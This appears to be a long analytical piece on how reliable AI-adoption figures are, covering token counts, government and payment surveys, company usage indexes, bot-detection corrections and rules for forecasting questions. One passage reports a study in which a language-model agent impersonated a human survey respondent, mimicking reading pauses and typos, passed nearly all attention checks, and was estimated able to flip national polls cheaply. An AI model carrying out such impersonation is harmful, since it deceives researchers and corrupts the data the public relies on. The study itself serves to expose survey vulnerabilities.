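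The 180% figure is still informative as a measure of adoption, because these developers did hand a great deal of work to AI. Using the same number in a forecast of economic growth would be a mistake.

### Where the counts are useful

Tokens are a better guide to demand for computing than user numbers, but they overstate how fast that demand grows. China's daily tokens nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026. Its computing capacity for AI rose by 177% in the year to June, Xinhua reports, and electricity use by internet data services has risen by a little over 40% so far this year, according to 每经网. The electricity figure covers a lot besides AI, but more efficient chips and models that need less computing also let each unit of power process more tokens. An electricity planner who assumed that power demand would grow as fast as tokens would build far too much capacity.

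A supplier's revenue depends more on the tokens it sells than on the tokens it processes. Google's API series is therefore a better guide to revenue than its overall total, which includes search summaries that nobody pays for directly. Spending data are a better check still, because the price per token varies so much between models. Tokenmaxxing doesn't distort revenue, because Anthropic earns the same from a useless task as from a useful one. But it makes next year's revenue less certain, because a customer can cut wasted use without losing anything.

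Token counts are most useful as a measure of delegated work inside one organisation that keeps its method fixed and checks what the tokens were used for. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, built a token leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a usage dashboard so that staff wouldn't compete on it. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talks to the heaviest users about what they are building. He said he learned more from seeing which developers had the highest cost per token than from the totals, because those developers tended to be doing deeper work. The company also cuts off anyone whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm that they meant it, which has caught runaway agents.

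## Checking usage figures against surveys, payments and official statistics

Surveys and payment records don't depend on server logs, as counts of users, tokens and downloads do. A statistical office can ask a firm whether it uses AI, and a card company can see whether the firm paid for any. Crawler traffic doesn't affect either source, though both have other errors, some of them large.

### What the US Census Bureau asks firms

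The main official measure of AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all employers outside farming. The Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a sample of 1.2 million. About 20,000 answered each of the last four surveys of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). That is about one in ten, so the result depends on how well those firms represent those that didn't answer.

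The bureau's survey asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% said they had, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The Census Bureau's survey of firms originally asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which would leave out a builder who used a chatbot only to write advertisements. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI used in "any of its business functions" instead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured use then rose from about 10% of firms to 17%. The old series had gained 3.9 percentage points in its last year, so the new wording added the equivalent of nearly two years' growth although firms hadn't changed what they did.

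The change meant that the Census Bureau had to start its series again, breaking continuity with its earlier figures. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's reasons for the change and reports that one Census economist opposed it because of this break. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, supported the change and publishes a rival index.

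The bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026) points out in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the examples in the question changed too. The share of firms answering yes was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. It had been rising by about 0.4 points per survey since the end of May, so both new readings are slightly below the trend. But the share also fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026, when the wording stayed the same, so the new name has had no clear effect on the share answering yes.

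The new name may have confused some firms. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share answering "do not know" at 13.9%, up from the 10% or 11% that Allen found at the end of 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. These firms are like the ad impressions that a measurement firm can't classify. If all of them did use AI, the true share of firms using it would be nearly 39%, not 25%.

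### The European question

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey that asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, for any purpose. The share using at least one rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, with Denmark highest at 42%, according to *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's report by the Italian telecoms group Gruppo TIM. The survey's main weakness for tracking AI is that it is slow. It also counts older techniques, so it doesn't measure the use of chatbots or agents.

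The American 25% and the European 20% can't be compared directly because the periods and questions differ. The St. Louis Fed's economists used the European answers to estimate what a European-style question would have found in the United States. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. If the same ratio held in America, 34% of firms would have been using AI in early 2025, twice the share found with the reworded Census question. The European survey's list of eight technologies may remind people of software they would otherwise forget, so the Census figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

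### Firms, workers and weights

Surveys of American businesses and workers taken within about three months of each other put AI use at anywhere from 18% to 78%, partly because they count different things. In a hypothetical town, nine firms have five employees each and use no AI, and a tenth has 255 employees, 60 of whom use it. There, 10% of firms use AI, 85% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it, and 20% of workers use it themselves.

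| Survey | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms that used AI in any function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | Workers at such firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Workers at firms that use AI | 78% |

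The two Census figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the other two come from Allen. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty questions senior managers. Allen thinks sample composition and the choice of unit explain most of the differences. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%.

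Much of the rest probably depends on how little use it takes for a respondent to say yes. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. A manager who uses a chatbot once a week may well say that the firm uses AI, while an employee filling in a government form might not think to mention it. Allen notes that managers may also feel some pressure to look up to date.

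Bots cause none of these gaps. A firm counts once in the Census survey whether it has one chatbot user or a thousand agents running overnight. This keeps automated use from inflating the figure, but it also means the figure doesn't measure how much work firms delegate.

### What firms pay for

Ramp's index doesn't rely on respondents' memories, because it uses payments made by Ramp's customers. A business counts as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index draws on more than 85,000 businesses and stood at 55.9% in September 2026.

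Those businesses all use Ramp, and they are probably newer and keener on software than the average American employer, but FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the result as "more than half of all businesses". Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared the company's own estimate of 50.4% for March 2026 with the government's 18.9%. Ramp argues that surveys are often unreliable, but a card company's customers aren't a random sample of employers. According to Allen's figures, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, and more than half have fewer than five. The Census survey is a better measure of the share of all firms that use AI.

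Payment data omit free chatbots and AI features built into other software, as the FRED Blog explains. They can also include forgotten subscriptions that renew every month though nobody uses them.

As in the Census survey, automation hardly affects the share of firms that count as adopters, but it does affect how much they pay. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a new version of the index that tracks spending per employee and reports subscriptions, coding agents and tokens bought for software separately. Spending on coding agents and tokens is a useful measure of delegated work, and few other published sources show it separately. Ramp also changed how it identifies AI spending in the new version, so older and newer figures may not match exactly.

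### Asking people directly

Surveys of individuals come closest to measuring how many people use AI. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23. In it, 49% said they use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

Pew also changed its wording. Through 2025, it asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever *used* it. In 2026, it asked whether people ever *use* ChatGPT and other chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 could truthfully answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the rise from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026 may understate ChatGPT's growth.

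Eurostat's household survey found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025. Data.europa.eu reports that roughly 40% of those aged 16 to 24 used it for learning.

Survey respondents may forget occasional use of AI or not realise that a phone feature uses it. They are worse at estimating how much they use it than at reporting whether they do. In mid-2025 Gallup found that 8% of American workers used AI daily, while in November daily use of generative AI was 12% in the Real-Time Population Survey. Some of that difference is growth, but the surveys also used different samples.

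### When software answers the survey

Bots are also a problem for online surveys. Many surveys recruit from *opt-in panels*, whose members sign up on a website and earn a small payment for each questionnaire. Researchers try to catch careless or automated respondents with *attention checks*, which are questions with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree".

In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could pass the attention checks in online surveys. He had a language model play an invented person, with details such as age, education and income, and remember its earlier answers to stay consistent. The agent paused for as long as such a person might need to read each question, moved the mouse, and typed its written answers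 one letter at a time, with mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks.

Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers, at about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the result of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

The numbers are small partly because that election was close, so a handful of answers could change who leads. The same number of bots would change an adoption figure much less. If 1,500 people answered a survey and 49% said they used AI, 52 bots that all said yes would raise the result only to 50.7%. Seriously distorting the figure would take hundreds of bots, which is possible in an opt-in panel where the payment exceeds the cost of an answer. Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many respondents are agents today.

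Surveys had false answers before AI agents, and these tended to be "yes" answers. In a Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. People who click yes to everything would also say that they use AI, and a simple script might do the same. A careful agent like Westwood's would answer as its invented person might, so it could raise or lower the survey's estimate of AI use.

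Pew recruits its own panel by post from a random sample of home addresses, so a fraudster can't join by opening many accounts, as they could on an opt-in site. The Census Bureau also chooses which firms to ask. Its respondents must log in, and a foreign internet address or a VPN (a service that masks the user's address) can produce an error, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*. Checking internet addresses alone would be weak protection because many agents use home connections, but inviting only selected firms limits the damage. A panel member or an office manager could still let an AI assistant fill in the form, but that would spoil only one response, from a real person or firm.

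The Real-Time Population Survey is more exposed to agents filling in questionnaires, because it recruits through commercial online panels and then adjusts the sample to match the population. The St. Louis Fed study that may be used to settle the forecasting question about AI-assisted working hours in 2030 is based on this survey, so agents' responses could affect the answer.

### Microsoft's and Anthropic's indexes

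Microsoft is one of two AI companies that publish indexes based on their own logs. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used generative AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts that share at 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States for the first quarter of 2026.

Microsoft's estimate starts with Windows users who agreed to share diagnostic data. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft calculates the share of these users who visited any of 19 listed services, such as ChatGPT and Claude. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. That minimum applies to all tracked activity, not just time spent with AI (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). Microsoft then multiplies the share by a factor for how common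 computers are in the country and adds an estimate for phones.

Suppose 30% of Windows users in a country visit an AI service, and the computer factor is 0.8. The desktop share is then 24%. If the phone factor is 0.5, the phone share is 12%. The two add up to 36%, but some people use AI on both devices. Microsoft assumes that using AI on one device makes a person no more likely to use it on the other, so the overlap is 12% of 24%, or about 3%, and the final estimate is 33%. People who use AI on one device probably are more likely to use it on the other, which would make the overlap larger and the estimate slightly too high, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge. The larger uncertainty is in the phone share. Microsoft bases it on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their web use, not on observed use of AI on phones.

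In countries where few users share data, including parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's own usage figure with the world average. If the country's rate of data sharing is half the world rate, the result is halfway between the two usage figures. For example, an observed 40% would become 30% before any scaling if the world average were 20%. Some of the apparent similarity between such countries therefore comes from the method.

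Misra and colleagues describe no bot filter, but their design excludes most automated use. A developer's program that calls a model directly doesn't visit a listed site, and agents running on cloud servers mostly don't use a Windows computer in the sample. An agent in a user's own browser doesn't change the count if that user is already included. A Windows machine running scripted chats all day would pass the 90-minute minimum but add only one user. Measures based on visits don't have this protection. Liu and Wang's World Bank ranking by ChatGPT traffic per internet user put Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top. Misra and colleagues suspect that a few heavy users produced that result.

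Anthropic's Economic Index sorts a sample of exchanges with Claude by type of task and doesn't estimate how many people use AI. The March 2026 edition covered one million conversations from February 5 to 12, some from the chatbot and some from the API, according to PPC Land. Anthropic introduced the API data in an earlier edition and found that API customers were much more likely than chatbot users to automate tasks.

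In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that coding tasks kept moving from the chatbot to more automated work through the API. Separate figures for the chatbot and the API show this shift, which an analyst who saw only the chatbot data could have mistaken for declining interest in AI coding.

In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of personal use rises at weekends in the chatbot, the coding agent Claude Code and the API. Software that ran the same jobs every day would not produce this pattern, so at least some programmatic use follows people's working week. But the index covers only one company's products, and a single script that runs often can contribute many of the exchanges in the sample.

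### The United States in early 2026

Microsoft and Pew both measured AI use in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and Pew's figure is much higher.

| | Microsoft | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 31.3% | 49% |
| Period | January to March 2026 | February 17 to 23, 2026 |
| Population | Ages 15 to 64 | Adults aged 18 and over |
| Who counts as a user | Anyone who used a listed service in the quarter | Anyone who says they ever use chatbots |
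| Evidence | Data from Windows computers, scaled up to other devices | Answers from a panel recruited by post |
| How automation could enter | Scripted Windows machines | False answers |

The figures need to cover the same ages before they can be compared. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 44% of all adults and 19% of those aged 65 and over use ChatGPT. People aged 65 and over are about 23% of American adults, so ChatGPT use among those aged 18 to 64 must be about 51%. If other chatbots have a similar age profile, about 57% of that group uses some chatbot. Pew's survey leaves out those aged 15 to 17, but they are too few to change the figure much. Matching the ages therefore widens the gap from 18 points to about 26.

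The definitions explain part of the 26-point gap, since someone who "ever" uses chatbots may not have used one that quarter. But in the Real-Time Population Survey, 86% of the people who used generative AI at work had done so in the previous week. If the same were true of chatbots in general, about 49% of Americans aged 18 to 64 would use one in a given week, and more than that over a quarter. The difference between "ever" and "this quarter" would account for at most 8 of the 26 points.

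That leaves a gap of about 18 points. Microsoft's phone adjustment is the most likely cause, because it would miss many users if people use their phones more for AI than for the rest of the web. Some of Pew's respondents may also have been thinking of a product that isn't on Microsoft's list. Sampling error in a survey of this size is less than two points either way.

Automation can explain very little of the 26-point gap between Microsoft's figure and Pew's. If 5% of the users in Microsoft's figure were scripted machines, removing them would lower it to 29.7% and widen the gap. Removing false answers from Pew's survey would narrow it. If 5% of respondents were bots or people clicking at random, and all of them said yes, the true figure for ages 18 to 64 would be just under 55% instead of 57%. That would close about 2 of the 26 points, and the assumption is pessimistic for a panel recruited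 by post.

Pew's result is the better starting point for estimating how many Americans use chatbots. Microsoft's log-based figure is probably much too low, so reducing it to correct for bots would make it less accurate.

### Choosing sources that fail differently

Two figures support each other best when their errors have different causes. If two companies both count scripted accounts as users and both overstate their totals by 20%, their figures will agree even though both are too high. A survey that recruits people by post doesn't include scripted accounts. It may miss people who never answer surveys, but there is no reason for that error to match the companies' error.

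Misra and colleagues compared Microsoft's index with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and concluded that the similarity made the index more credible. Searches are a weak check because both sources record what people do online and miss much the same people. Searches could also rise when a product is in the news, even if no more people are using it.

Two log-based figures can appear to agree by accident. Microsoft's 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 is about 950 million, which looks close to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in February. But Microsoft's figure covers a whole quarter and all the services on its list. At DataReportal's ratio of 1.3 monthly users for each weekly one, ChatGPT alone would have had nearly 1.2 billion users in a month, so the two figures differ by hundreds of millions of people. Duplicate accounts in OpenAI's count and an undercount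 of phone users in Microsoft's could both contribute. National surveys like Pew's could show which matters more, but a third log-based figure might not.

Sources that disagree about the level of AI use can still confirm a trend. Between March and September 2026, Ramp's index rose by 5.5 points and the Census Bureau's figure rose by about 5, although one put the level at more than twice the other. Ramp's main error comes from its mix of customers, while the bureau's comes from respondents' limited knowledge of their own firms. Because these errors have different causes, the two increases together are good evidence that business use of AI grew over those six months, unless Ramp's change of method produced its increase.

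## Correcting usage figures and writing forecasts on them

Someone with only one usage figure and nothing to compare it with can still correct it or work out how far off it could be. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the inputs is harder because companies publish few of them. The examples use invented numbers except where they name a source.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A bot detector misses some bots and flags some people. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bots that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people that it does not flag. Medical screening tests make the same two kinds of error. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating the share of people who have a disease from the share who test positive. The same formula can estimate the share of visitors that are bots from the share that the detector flags.

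The flagged share of visits has two parts, the bots that the detector caught and the people it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

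Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% flags 10% of 100,000 visits. The true share of bot visits is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 14%. At that share, the detector would flag about 8,280 of 13,800 bot visits and 1,720 of 86,200 human visits, for a total of 10,000. If the detector's sensitivity were only 30%, the same 10% would mean that about 29% of the visits came from bots.

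| True share when 10% of visits are flagged | Specificity 99% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90% | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Sensitivity 60% | 15% | 14% | 9% |
| Sensitivity 30% | 31% | 29% | 20% |

The correction can raise or lower the estimated bot share. Suppose a detector flags 10% of visits. If its specificity is 90%, it would flag that many on a site with no bots, and researchers at the University of Bamberg found error rates around 10% in live systems. If its specificity is 85%, the formula gives a negative bot share, because the detector would flag 15% of visits even with no bots. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving out combinations of values that give a negative share. Such a result means the assumed specificity is wrong or comes from a test on different traffic.

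An analyst normally estimates sensitivity and specificity from a small test, which adds uncertainty of its own. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share, which in plain notation is:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *a*(1 − *a*)*p*²/*m* + *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)²/*r*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged share of *n* visits and *p* is the corrected share. The analyst measured the sensitivity *a* on *m* known bots and the specificity *b* on *r* known people.

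If the detector flagged 120 of 200 known bots and 10 of 500 known people, the corrected 14% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the margin would be 0.3 points. A longer log would therefore hardly reduce the margin, but testing the detector on more known bots and people would. In the HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive, and the corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that error arose because the test's validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

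### Why sensitivity is hard to know

A company can measure specificity by recruiting visitors known to be people, but measuring sensitivity requires a representative sample of bots, including those nobody has noticed.

Bots that have already been caught are the easiest to collect for testing a detector, but they make it look better than it is. Suppose a site has 1,000 bots and the operator has identified 400 of them. The detector flags 380 of those 400, so the operator estimates its sensitivity at 95%. If it flags only 100 of the other 600, its real sensitivity is 48%. If the detector flags 10% of all visits and has a specificity of 98%, correcting with the 95% estimate would give a bot share of 9% when the true share was 17%.

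Running one's own bots avoids this problem but measures sensitivity only for those bots. The tests of Integral Ad Science's tools described earlier found sensitivities of about 83% for a crawler that announces itself, 23% for one that often looks like Chrome, and 17% for traffic that a researcher bought. If the specificity was 98% in each case, a flagged share of 10% would imply a true bot share of 10%, 38% or 53%, respectively. A real site gets a mix of bots, so a tool's overall sensitivity there depends on proportions that the operator doesn't know.

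*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of disease surveillance, notes that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is reliable in large samples "under constant test characteristics". Bot operators can break that condition by deliberately changing their bots to evade detection. Suppose bots make a steady 20% of visits while the detector's sensitivity falls from 60% to 30%. The flagged share drops from 13.6% to 7.6%. An analyst who keeps using the old sensitivity would conclude that bots had fallen from 20% of visits to under 10%.

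Repeating the test every month or so, with the newest agents included, would catch much of this drift. An analyst who can't run tests should at least try a range of sensitivities. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* examines formal ways to include uncertainty about a test in the result. In a Bayesian version, the analyst starts with a distribution of plausible sensitivities and gets a distribution of corrected shares. If every sensitivity from 30% to 60% is equally likely, the share in the first example lies between 14% and 29%, with a median of 19%.

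### Bounds on the number of people

Outsiders don't have even a flagged share for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Radar Digital reports that there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people that number represents, and no proof that OpenAI has manipulated it. In this situation a lower and an upper bound are more honest than a single corrected number:

people = accounts × (1 − automated share) / accounts per person

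If software runs between 2% and 15% of the 1.2 billion accounts, and people have between 1 and 1.1 accounts each on average, then between 0.93 billion and 1.18 billion people have accounts. The low estimate uses the two high values (1.2 billion × 0.85 / 1.1), and the high estimate uses the two low values (1.2 billion × 0.98 / 1).

An automated share of 15% would mean 180 million accounts, which seems a generous maximum. The limit of 1.1 accounts per person is more likely to be too low. Facebook's estimates for 2021 imply about 1.13, and OpenAI's cookie count may push the ratio higher. At 1.3 accounts per person, the lower bound would fall to 0.78 billion. The figure of "1.2 billion" could also be rounded from anything between 1.15 and 1.25 billion, which widens the original range slightly, to 0.89 to 1.23 billion.

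These bounds show that more than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT each week, but not whether more than a billion people do. Anyone whose decision depends on that needs better inputs, because a more elaborate formula wouldn't settle the question.

The true figure is more likely to be somewhere in the middle of the bounds than at either end, because reaching either end takes two extreme assumptions at once. But nobody has the data to put a probability on that, so the bounds are not a margin of error.

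### Growth when the automated share rises

For growth, a constant error does no harm. If 20% of a company's accounts were automated last year and 20% are automated now, the number of people has grown exactly as fast as the published count. The trouble starts when the share changes:

growth factor for people = growth factor of the count × (1 − later share) / (1 − earlier share)

Suppose the number of accounts doubles from 100 million to 200 million in 12 months while the automated share goes from 5% to 20%. The number of people rises 68%, from 95 million to 160 million, and at that rate it doubles in 16 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 1.68). The number of automated accounts increases eightfold, from 5 million to 40 million. The automated share would have to reach 52.5% for the number of people to stay at 95 million.

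ChatGPT's weekly user count roughly doubled during 2025, from under 400 million in January to nearly 800 million, according to Epoch AI. Even if the share of automated accounts had risen from 2% to 15%, the number of people would still have grown by about 73%. In 2026, IT之家 reported a jump of 200 million in two months. To explain all of it, automated accounts would have had to grow from 2% to 18% of the total, or from 20 million to about 220 million. That is hard to believe, and if the growth wasn't real, a change in whom OpenAI counts would be a more likely reason.

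Small distortions in growth become large ones when a forecaster extends a curve. Adoption often follows an S-shape, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off as a product runs out of new users. Forecasters usually describe it with a *logistic curve*:

users at time *t* = ceiling / (1 + e^(−rate × (*t* − midpoint)))

A logistic curve has three parameters. The ceiling is the level where growth stops, the midpoint is the time when use reaches half the ceiling, and the growth rate sets how steeply the curve rises. Three counts taken at equal intervals are enough to determine all three. In this example, the number of human users follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of exactly one billion, but the company publishes a count that includes a growing share of automated accounts.

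| | People | Automated share | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 million | 5% | 211 million |
| After one year | 400 million | 12% | 455 million |
| After two years | 640 million | 20% | 800 million |
| Curve's forecast for year three | 826 million | | 1,116 million |
| Curve's ceiling | 1,000 million | | 1,458 million |

The published count in year two is 25% higher than the number of people, but the ceiling fitted to it is 46% too high. The fitted midpoint is also about five months late, so the product seems to have more growth ahead than it does. If the automated share had been a constant 5%, the ceiling would have been only 5% too high and the midpoint would have been right.

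Even without bots, a fitted ceiling is sensitive to small changes in the counts. Rounding the three published counts to the nearest ten million raises the ceiling from 1,458 million to 1,546 million. A forecaster shouldn't rely much on where a curve levels off when the series is as short and as rounded as ChatGPT's.

A company can also make its growth look slower than it was by cleaning up its data. If the company in the example began removing automated accounts in year three, its published count would rise only 3%, from 800 million to 826 million, even though the number of people grew by 29% that year.

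### How forecasting questions define use

A forecasting question needs a *resolution rule*, which states what evidence will decide the answer. Without one, a forecast can be both right and wrong. For example, Matthew Prince's forecast that bots would overtake people was right for page requests but wrong for all traffic.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, one question was *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users in 2025?* It was to be decided mainly by official information from OpenAI, but a "consensus of reputable sources", including Similarweb and Sensor Tower, could also decide it. The rule didn't define a user. On December 18, with two weeks left, the question's creator added that robots didn't count. Two days later the creator called 900 million weekly users strong evidence for a billion monthly ones. On December 22 the creator worried that the 900 million might include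 people reaching the models through other companies' software, and decided that anyone arguing for "yes" had to show that the users were human.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have shown that. The late change made the question depend on what OpenAI discloses rather than on ChatGPT's size. After these clarifications, the market price implied a 20% chance of "yes".

A market with the same text attracted $421,000 in trades from 1,023 traders, according to Struct's *Will ChatGPT reach 1B monthly active users in 2025*. That market's rule didn't mention bots, so the two markets could have resolved to opposite answers on the same facts.

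The choice of source could also have decided the outcome. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it*, Sensor Tower's estimate for the ChatGPT app didn't pass a billion monthly users until May 2026, which points to "no" for 2025. But that estimate leaves out people who use only the website. OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which would already have been 1.04 billion monthly users at DataReportal's ratio of 1.3 monthly users to each weekly one.

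Traders on Manifold tried to calculate the ratio of monthly to weekly users. One started from an estimate that 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users were active on any given day, and assumed that every user was equally likely to be one of them. The chance of a user being inactive for a whole week is then 0.64 to the seventh power, or 4.4%, so 900 million weekly users would mean only 941 million monthly ones. Another trader objected that some people use ChatGPT much more than others. If 34% of users came every day and the rest once a month, the daily share would still be 36%, but 900 million weekly users would mean 1.8 billion monthly ones.

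Another question, *Daily LLM assistant personal usage exceeds 2 hours for >10% of users*, is more specific about acceptable evidence. The evidence must cover at least a month and exclude work use, and it can come from an AI company or a measurement firm such as Similarweb or Pew. But the answer can be "yes" only if somebody publishes how time is distributed among a chatbot's users. Otherwise the answer is "no", however long people spend. The quoted wording on time also leaves unclear whether to count an agent that runs for two hours while its owner does something else.

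The Forecasting Research Institute writes longer rules for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for the share of US work hours that generative AI assists. The answer comes from a new edition of the St. Louis Fed study if there is one. Otherwise, institute staff pick a similar national survey, and if none is acceptable, the panel estimates the answer itself. When the study gives a range, the answer is the midpoint.

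This measure depends on what workers report, so it can miss work they delegate to AI. An employee who used to spend two hours writing a report with a chatbot might now spend five minutes briefing an agent that works alone for two hours. The employee's assisted hours would fall even though AI was doing more of the job.

The work-hours rule also doesn't cover revisions to a survey, and the St. Louis Fed's economists revised theirs. Forecasters saw a starting level of 2%, from an early version of the study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, so Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is given as 9 times the starting level in Manifold's copy of the question and as roughly four times by Murphy and colleagues.

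The same panel's question on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, has better rules for such changes. If the publisher alters the original problems, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If there is evidence that a model trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or throw out that model's score. Usage questions could copy the first rule by judging the answer by the definition in force when the question opened.

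### One question rewritten

The Manifold question about ChatGPT is worth rewriting because so many people traded on the same wording. The new version is for 2027 and uses weekly users, the figure OpenAI publishes. Forecasters answer with a number instead of yes or no, so a small change in what OpenAI counts causes a small error and can't reverse the answer.

| | 2025 question | Rewritten question |
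|---|---|---|
| What to forecast | Whether ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users by December 31, 2025 | The last weekly user count for ChatGPT that OpenAI publishes between July 1 and December 31, 2027 |
| Unit | "Monthly active users", with no definition | Accounts, plus browsers without a login, that sent ChatGPT at least one message in seven days |
| Source | OpenAI, or a consensus of analytics firms, filings and media | OpenAI's website or a securities filing; the filing wins if they differ. No outside estimates, and no conversion from daily or monthly counts |
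| Agents | No rule until December 18, then humans only | An account counts if OpenAI counts it, even if software sent the message. Use of the API, Codex or ChatGPT Work alone does not count |
| Change of method | No rule | Use OpenAI's figure under the old method if it publishes one. Otherwise use its last figure from 2027 before the change. If there is none, cancel the question |
| Combined totals | No rule | Treat a total that covers several products as a change of method |
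| No new figure | No rule | Cancel the question |

OpenAI doesn't publish a count of humans, so a question that excludes bots needs someone to estimate how many there are, and traders would end up betting on that person's judgement. It is cleaner to forecast the published number, which includes automated accounts, and then convert it to people. Under the earlier assumptions, a forecast of 1.5 billion accounts would mean between 1.16 and 1.47 billion people.

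In July 2026, CTV News reported that OpenAI's figure of more than a billion active users covered several products together. Under the rewritten rule on combined totals, that figure wouldn't have settled the forecast. Such a strict rule means the organisers may have to cancel the forecast. That risk is real because OpenAI's president has told staff to concentrate on revenue, and the company could stop announcing user counts.

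A forecaster who wants to count people directly could use a survey. One possible question is what percentage of American adults will say they ever use AI chatbots in Pew Research Center's first survey of 2027, with the same wording as in 2026. The 2026 result was 49%. If Pew changes the wording again, the organisers should cancel that question too.

### Which of Todd's forecasts were hard to inflate

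Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the general public and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His conclusion would be weaker if automation had inflated the results.

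| Target | Forecast | Outcome | How the outcome could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 | Hardly at all, since others can check a proof |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Problems leak into training data |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | The chosen tasks may be easier than real work |
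| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | One strong month, multiplied by 12 |
| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Faulty memories and revised surveys |

None of these targets is a count of users, visits or tokens, so bots can't explain the pattern Todd found. The mathematics result was the hardest to inflate, but it and the two test scores are evidence of what AI can do, and only the last two rows concern adoption.

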